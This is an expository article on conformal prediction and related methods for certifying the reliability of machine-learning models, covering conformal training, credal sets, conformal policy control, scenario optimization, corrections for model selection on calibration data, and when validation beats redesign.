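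Such a bound could be one figure in a wider safety assessment. If at most 1% of boxes cut off part of the runway and an independent check detects 99% of those errors, an undetected error occurs in at most one image in 10,000. Conformal prediction supports only the 1% figure. The developer has to measure the 99% on images where the detector has failed, because an image that causes the detector to fail may also cause the check to fail. Aviation's limits for catastrophic failures are too low for testing alone to show that the whole aircraft meets them.

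The rules are still developing. In November 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviacionaldia, 2025) describes these as a general framework, which a second proposal planned for 2026 would apply to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency was still moving towards those specific requirements in September 2026.

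According to EASA slides on the proposed AI Act, developers must examine their data for harmful biases, especially where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A planner creates this kind of feedback when its vehicle changes how others move, so a single calibration on old recordings can't satisfy the requirement.

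## What is the difference between validating a model and designing it to be reliable?

Post-hoc calibration adds a guarantee to a finished model without improving the model. If a developer calibrates a runway detector and the enlarged boxes are too big to be useful, calibrating again won't fix the problem. The margin added to the boxes depends on the detector's errors, so a smaller margin requires a better detector.

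### Why even guesswork passes

Suppose a classifier gives random scores to ten labels. After calibration at an error level of 0.1, each label, correct or not, has about a 90% chance of staying in the prediction set. The sets therefore contain about nine of the ten labels and include the correct one 90% of the time. A model that gives all ten labels the same score does equally well once random noise breaks the ties. A classifier that is confidently right on 95% of pictures also has 90% coverage, but its sets contain only about one label.

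An auditor who measures only coverage on 1,000 new cases will find that each model's prediction sets contain the true label about 900 times, which gives no reason to prefer one model. Since coverage is guaranteed, Bellotti and Zhao judge the performance of a conformal method by the size of its sets. Calibration alone doesn't show that a model is useful either. In Huang's example, a model that ignores its input and assigns equal probability to every label is perfectly calibrated if the labels are equally common, even though it has learned nothing.

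Comparing two models by the size of their prediction sets is fair only if both are tested on the same cases at the same error level. Even then, a model can produce smaller sets by leaving out the correct answer more often on hard cases, so the auditor should also compare coverage across groups.

### Coverage and belief

*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, by Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), argues that a prediction set with 90% coverage is not a statement of belief about an individual case, because the set for a case can depend on which other cases are common.

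Suppose a model's price errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of £5,000 for standard flats and £20,000 for unusual homes. An estate agent calibrates it with the plain error score and a target of 90%. Every home gets a margin of about £10,000 in a town where one home in ten is unusual, and about £26,000 in a town where half are. The same standard flat therefore gets a much wider interval in the second town, although the agent knows just as much about it. The share of unusual homes nearby shouldn't change a belief about the flat's price.

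Datta and colleagues also prove that if someone treats conformal outputs as probabilities for each next case and keeps updating them as data arrive, there is a collection of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Philosophers and statisticians call this a Dutch book and take it as a sign of incoherent beliefs. The collection may have to be infinite, so it seems unlikely that anyone would lose money this way. The dependence on other cases is a more practical problem, because it affects anyone who moves a calibrated system to a new town.

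A forecaster can hold perfectly coherent beliefs and still be wrong most of the time. Huang notes that Bayesian methods, which start with explicit beliefs and update them by the rules of probability, lose much of their advantage in calibration when the assumed model is wrong. Datta and colleagues don't dispute the coverage guarantee, and they recommend conformal prediction as a final check on top of a probabilistic model. A later stage that needs to update the uncertainty or feed it into a controller should use the model's probabilities, not the prediction set.

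### Training a model to give smaller sets

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for giving the true label a high probability, but ignores the sets that calibration will later produce. Conformal training is meant to take those sets into account. In *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021) simulate calibration within every training batch.

1. Split the batch of labelled examples at random into two halves.
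2. Use the first half as a small calibration set to find a threshold.
3. Apply that threshold to build prediction sets for the second half.
4. Penalize each set for every label beyond the first, and adjust the model to reduce the penalty.

Step 4 needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the model. A label is normally either in the set or out of it, so a tiny adjustment usually leaves the set's size the same and gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. Stutz and colleagues therefore let labels belong to a set partially:

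membership = 1 / (1 + exp(−(threshold − score) / T))

T controls how gradual the cutoff is. For the ranger's dusk picture, with a threshold of 0.72 and T = 0.1, fox has a membership of 0.94, coyote 0.57, dog 0.14 and wolf 0.08. The soft size is 1.74 and the penalty is 0.74. Lowering the probability of coyote slightly now reduces the penalty slightly. Training also computes the threshold with a smoothed version of sorting, so it takes into account how each adjustment moves the threshold.

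This process invalidates the guarantee because the soft sets only approximate real ones, the threshold changes with every batch, and the model has been trained on the examples used to set it. Stutz and colleagues therefore discard the training thresholds and calibrate the finished model on fresh examples in the usual way. This gives the same guarantee as for any other model, though the sets are different.

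The next table shows the average number of labels in a prediction set at an error level of 1%. The simple score is one minus the label's probability, and the cumulative score adds up probabilities from the most likely label down.

| Task (possible labels) | Simple score, ordinary training | Simple score, conformal training | Cumulative score, ordinary training | Cumulative score, conformal training |
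|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits (10) | 2.23 | 2.11 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing (10) | 2.05 | 1.67 | 2.36 | 1.72 |
| EMNIST characters (52) | 2.66 | 2.49 | 4.23 | 2.87 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (10) | 2.93 | 2.84 | 3.30 | 2.93 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (100) | 10.63 | 10.44 | 16.62 | 12.73 |

Conformal training shrank the prediction sets by 2% to 19% with the simple score and by 11% to 32% with the cumulative one. On CIFAR-100, however, switching from the cumulative to the simple score shrank the sets by 36% without any retraining, more than conformal training achieved with either score. Some users will still prefer the cumulative score because it tends to spread coverage more evenly. On both photograph datasets, the researchers trained only a final layer on top of a fixed network, so conformal training may have had little room to shrink the sets with the simple score.

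Whole models trained from scratch with the method got the top label right 2% to 6% less often than ordinarily trained ones, yet their prediction sets were smaller. At 99% coverage, set size depends heavily on where the true label ranks when it isn't first, which accuracy doesn't measure. The method also needs large batches. With 100 examples per batch, training on the digits failed to converge, probably because the 50 used for calibration were too few for a 1% error level.

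Conformal training can also influence which labels appear together. A dermatologist might not want a list of harmless conditions to include a frightening one without good reason. Stutz and colleagues tested a similar case by penalizing prediction sets for human-made objects that also contained something natural. The share of human-made objects with such mixed sets fell from 40% to 16%, but the average set grew to 16.5 labels, compared with 10 or 11 without the penalty. Coverage still had to be 99%, so the model added other labels to make up for the ones it excluded.

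Later papers report larger reductions in set size. A threshold computed from half a batch is noisy, so *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training* (2025) learns the threshold as a separate problem alongside the model. Its sets were 20.46% smaller than those of the best earlier conformal training method. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds* (2025) avoids soft sets. It gives more weight to training examples whose true label ranks low, because the average rank limits the average set size, and it reports sets 21.38% smaller on average than earlier conformal training. The two percentages come from separate comparisons, so they can't be added together. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) adapts the size penalty to each class, and *C-Adapter* (2024) adjusts a classifier that has already been trained.

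### Empirical and certified reliability

Huang distinguishes between empirical reliability, where a method improves a model's uncertainty estimates in tests but guarantees nothing, and certified reliability, where a theorem guarantees a stated property. Bayesian learning and penalties for miscalibration during training provide empirical reliability, while conformal prediction provides certified reliability. Conformal training combines the two, because it produces smaller prediction sets in tests and a theorem guarantees their coverage.

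The distinction helps in reading Huang's own method for small models. Suppose the ranger's camera can run only a small classifier, while a large one runs on a server she can't reach from the reserve. Before installing the camera, she runs both models on the same unlabelled pictures and measures how far apart their probabilities are. Conformal calibration turns these distances into a threshold. In the field, the camera forms a credal set, the collection of all sets of probabilities within that threshold of the small model's. The credal set contains the large model's probabilities at the chosen rate.

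The camera then needs a single set of probabilities. For each label, Huang finds the lowest and highest probability in the collection and picks a value between them. The value is the same fraction of the way from lowest to highest for every label, and that fraction is chosen so that the values add up to one.

| | fox | coyote | wolf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
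| Highest probability | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.35 |
| Halfway between | 0.65 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 1.00 |

Huang tested this on three classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. With suitable settings, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell by about 4% on the photographs and 5% on the sentences, compared with the unadjusted small model. Compared with a Bayesian method that takes little compute, it fell by about 3% and 2%.

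The certificate covers only the claim that the credal set contains the large model's probabilities, not these improvements. Those probabilities may be wrong. If the large model confidently mistakes coyotes for foxes, a credal set that includes this mistake still counts as a success. The certificate also doesn't cover the single set of probabilities that the camera finally uses, and strengthening it by raising the target coverage can make those probabilities worse. On the photographs, the method beat both alternatives when target coverage was 85% to 92%, but at higher targets the credal sets grew and both calibration and accuracy eventually declined.

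### Limiting how far a new policy can go

Conformal methods can also restrict what a system does. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with two policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. One is known to be safe enough, and the other has been optimized for performance but not tested for safety. The method caps the optimized policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results to add up to one.

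An invented medical assistant with three possible responses shows the effect of β = 2.

| Response | Safe policy | New policy | New policy after capping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer the patient to a doctor | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Give general advice | 45% | 30% | 60% |
| Recommend a drug | 5% | 60% | 20% |

The cap limits drug recommendations to 10%, and rescaling then doubles every figure. The result would be exactly the safe policy with β = 0.2, and the new policy with a very large β.

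The method chooses β using records of outcomes under the safe policy and any later policies. It weights each recorded action by how much more often the capped policy would take it, and assigns the unknown next case the worst possible loss. It then raises β in steps from the safest value and stops before the weighted loss exceeds the permitted level α. The method requires no retraining, and a user can change α later and rerun the calculation.

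The guarantee is slightly weaker than a limit of α. For losses between 0 and B,

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one calibration example were replaced. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 28%. The extra term is needed because a capped policy isn't always safer with a lower cap, so the usual proof of risk control fails.

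Prinster and colleagues call their approach a step towards "safety-by-design", in contrast to "train, deploy, and pray". The description is fair in one respect, because the user sets the acceptable risk before deployment and that limit changes how the system acts, whereas an ordinary prediction set only describes what might be true. An action that the safe policy almost never takes also stays rare unless β is very large, which is sensible when nobody knows the action's consequences.

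But the safety comes mostly from the starting policy. Somebody has to know that its risk is at most α and define a loss that captures the harm. The environment also has to stay the same, so the theorem doesn't cover patients who start to follow the assistant's advice differently. The guarantee is an average over situations and calibration sets, and it assumes exact weights, which take too much computation to calculate. The experiments use approximate weights, so their results support the method but aren't covered by the theorem.

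In one test, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. The cap kept violations under control, and when α, the tolerated violation rate, was above 0.6, it also slightly improved the best solutions, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. Tolerating that many violations is fine for computer-generated sequences, but the result is little evidence of how the method would work for a medical assistant. In a second test, where a model chose its own training examples, the method held violations to a limit of 20% and sometimes gave more accurate predictions than unrestricted choice.

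### Certifying a decision with the data that shaped it

Conformal training and policy control both need data that was not used for optimization. The scenario approach, which comes from control engineering, can use the same data to optimize a decision and certify it. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) explains the method and connects it to conformal prediction.

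Suppose a grid operator buys reserve power from ten stations and wants the cheapest combination that would have prevented a shortage on each of 1,000 recorded days. The combination has ten free variables. The operator wants to know the violation probability, which is the chance that the combination fails on a new day.

With the new day added to the 1,000, there are 1,001 days. In a problem of this kind, at most ten of them determine the cheapest combination for all 1,001, and removing any other day leaves it unchanged. If the new day isn't one of those ten, the combination the operator has already chosen works on that day too. Each of the 1,001 days is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance of a violation is at most 10/1,001, or about 1%. In general, with d free variables and n scenarios, the chance is at most d/(n + 1).

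That is an average over all the records the operator might have had. For the combination actually chosen, the scenario approach gives a bound with a stated confidence:

P(violation probability ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summing over i from 0 to d − 1

The sum is the chance of fewer than d successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability ε. With one free variable (d = 1), it is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 for n = 1,000 gives ε ≈ 0.003, the same value as for a robot that completes 1,000 test runs without a failure.

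| Free variables | Limit on the average violation probability | Limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 50 | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 11.6% |

The bound requires independent scenarios and a convex problem with a unique best solution. Convex means roughly that any mixture of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable. Training a large neural network isn't a convex problem. Even if it were, the bound would be useless with millions of free variables and only thousands of examples.

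For small problems, using all the data both to choose a combination and to bound its violation probability can be better than splitting the data. If the operator chose the combination using 500 days and tested it on the other 500, its violation probability could be about 2%. Ten failures in the test would then give an upper limit of 3.4% at 95% confidence, about twice the 1.6% in the table. But some problems have fewer decisive days than free variables, and for these a separate test could give a much lower limit than the scenario bound.

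Split conformal prediction is a scenario problem with one free variable, the threshold. The ranger wants the lowest threshold that is at least as high as all but one of her 19 scores, which is the 18th smallest score. When the user may discard r scenarios, the average limit becomes (r + d)/(n + 1), which is (1 + 1)/20 = 10% for her. O'Sullivan and colleagues use this scenario approach to derive both the marginal guarantee and the guarantee for a single calibrated system. Conversely, they also derive the average scenario bound from conformal prediction with a suitable score.

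Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, extends the second argument to discarded scenarios. A new scenario can cause a violation only if, once added to the data, it would help determine the decision or be among those the user discards. Calafiore notes that this explains a known bound without improving it. It also shows that each free variable in the optimization weakens the guarantee as much as one permitted exception does. Calibration needs little data because it adjusts only one number.

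### Choosing a model with the calibration set

Picking the best of several finished models also counts as optimization, and many users do it with the calibration set. Suppose an estate agent calibrates ten price models on the same 19 sales and keeps the one with the narrowest intervals. In the extreme case where the models are equally good and their errors are unrelated, the chosen model's intervals are narrowest only by chance. Its coverage averages about 78%, down from 90% for each model before the choice. With 1,000 sales, chance has less effect, and coverage averages about 88.5%.

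Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, trace the problem to exchangeability. The calibration sales influence the choice of model and the new sale doesn't, so the new sale is no longer interchangeable with the others. They cite a lower limit on coverage when someone selects among M models using n independent examples:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − [√(½ ln(2M)) + 1/3 − (1 − α)/√n] / √n

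For a target of 90% and 1,000 examples, this bound gives 85.2% with ten models and 83.9% with a hundred. It falls slowly as models are added because it depends on their number only through a logarithm. It is also loose, since it gives only 87.2% for a single model, where there is nothing to choose.

One correction is to run the method at a stricter error level, lowered by the amount the bound subtracts from the guaranteed coverage. With 200 examples and ten models, that amount is 10.6 percentage points, which is more than the original error level of 10%, so no finite interval would be wide enough. Another correction is to choose the model on one part of the calibration data and set the threshold on the rest. This restores the guarantee exactly but leaves fewer examples for each step.

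Liang and colleagues propose a third correction, ModSel-CP, which includes the new case in the selection. As in full conformal prediction, it tries each possible answer for the new case and selects a model as if that answer were known. This treats all the examples alike, so the guarantee holds for exchangeable data without splitting. With the plain error score, the calculation is short. The method finds every model that some answer for the new case would have led it to select, puts an interval of the leading model's width around each of their predictions, and combines the intervals. If the leading model predicts £300,000 with a margin of £20,000, and two close competitors predict £304,000 and £310,000, the final interval runs from £280,000 to £330,000. When the top models agree, the correction barely widens the interval. In simulations and a test on real data, ModSel-CP gave tighter intervals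 than the earlier corrections.

*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) lets users pick a different predictor for each new case by recalibrating after the choice, provided that the rule for choosing doesn't depend on the calibration data.

The same problem arises when a user sees that the sets are too large and raises the error level. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) corrects for this with confidence bands that hold for every error level at once. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the classical form of these bands allows coverage to fall up to 4.3 percentage points below the stated level, whichever level the user chooses.

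Gauthier describes a method that fixes the size of the prediction set first. A doctor who can order only three tests gets at most three diagnoses, along with the highest coverage the method can certify for them. The method uses e-values, which measure evidence against a candidate answer and remain valid even when the user picks the error level after seeing the data. The certified coverage may be low for a difficult patient, but the doctor then knows that three tests may not be enough.

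Trying out prompts, temperatures or scores on the calibration set is model selection too, so it needs the same corrections. A developer who makes these choices on other data first can calibrate as usual.

### When to validate and when to redesign

The argument for relying on validation is that it doesn't depend on how the model was built. A hospital can calibrate a commercial system whose training it knows nothing about, and an outside auditor can repeat the measurement on new patients. As *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, the ability to use existing models becomes more valuable as training gets more expensive. Claims about design are also easy to get wrong. A Bayesian model may rest on a false assumption, and a training method that worked on photographs may fail on X-rays. Every design method described above that certifies coverage of the true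 answer gets its guarantee from a separate calibration step, so a hospital that can't do both design and validation should choose validation. If the prediction sets are then too large, the hospital can try another score with very little extra work.

The argument for design is that validation can reveal a failure or work around it, but can't remove its cause. If a scan doesn't show the tumour, a threshold can at most return a longer list of diagnoses. A better scanner would shorten the list and help patients. A poor model may also leave nothing worth certifying, as happened in most attempts in the routing experiment. Calibration can't show that disasters are as rare as aviation requires, but a design can sometimes make them impossible. A robot arm whose motor is too weak to break a bone doesn't need a calibration set for that danger, and it stays safe in rooms the tests didn't cover.

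This second argument seems stronger for severe harm, provided the design actually rules the harm out. Conformal training makes prediction sets smaller, and policy control keeps a policy close to a familiar one. Neither rules the harm out, and both still depend on data that resemble later use. For ordinary errors, the choice between validation and design is mostly about where to use effort and labelled examples.

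Adding calibration labels soon brings little benefit. With 1,000 examples, a user who wants 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90% needs average coverage of only 91.5%. Using 10,000 would lower this to about 90.5%, so the prediction sets would barely shrink. After setting aside 1,000 labels for calibration, a team would therefore usually gain more by using the next 9,000 to improve the model, unless it needs separate thresholds for many groups or a very low error level.
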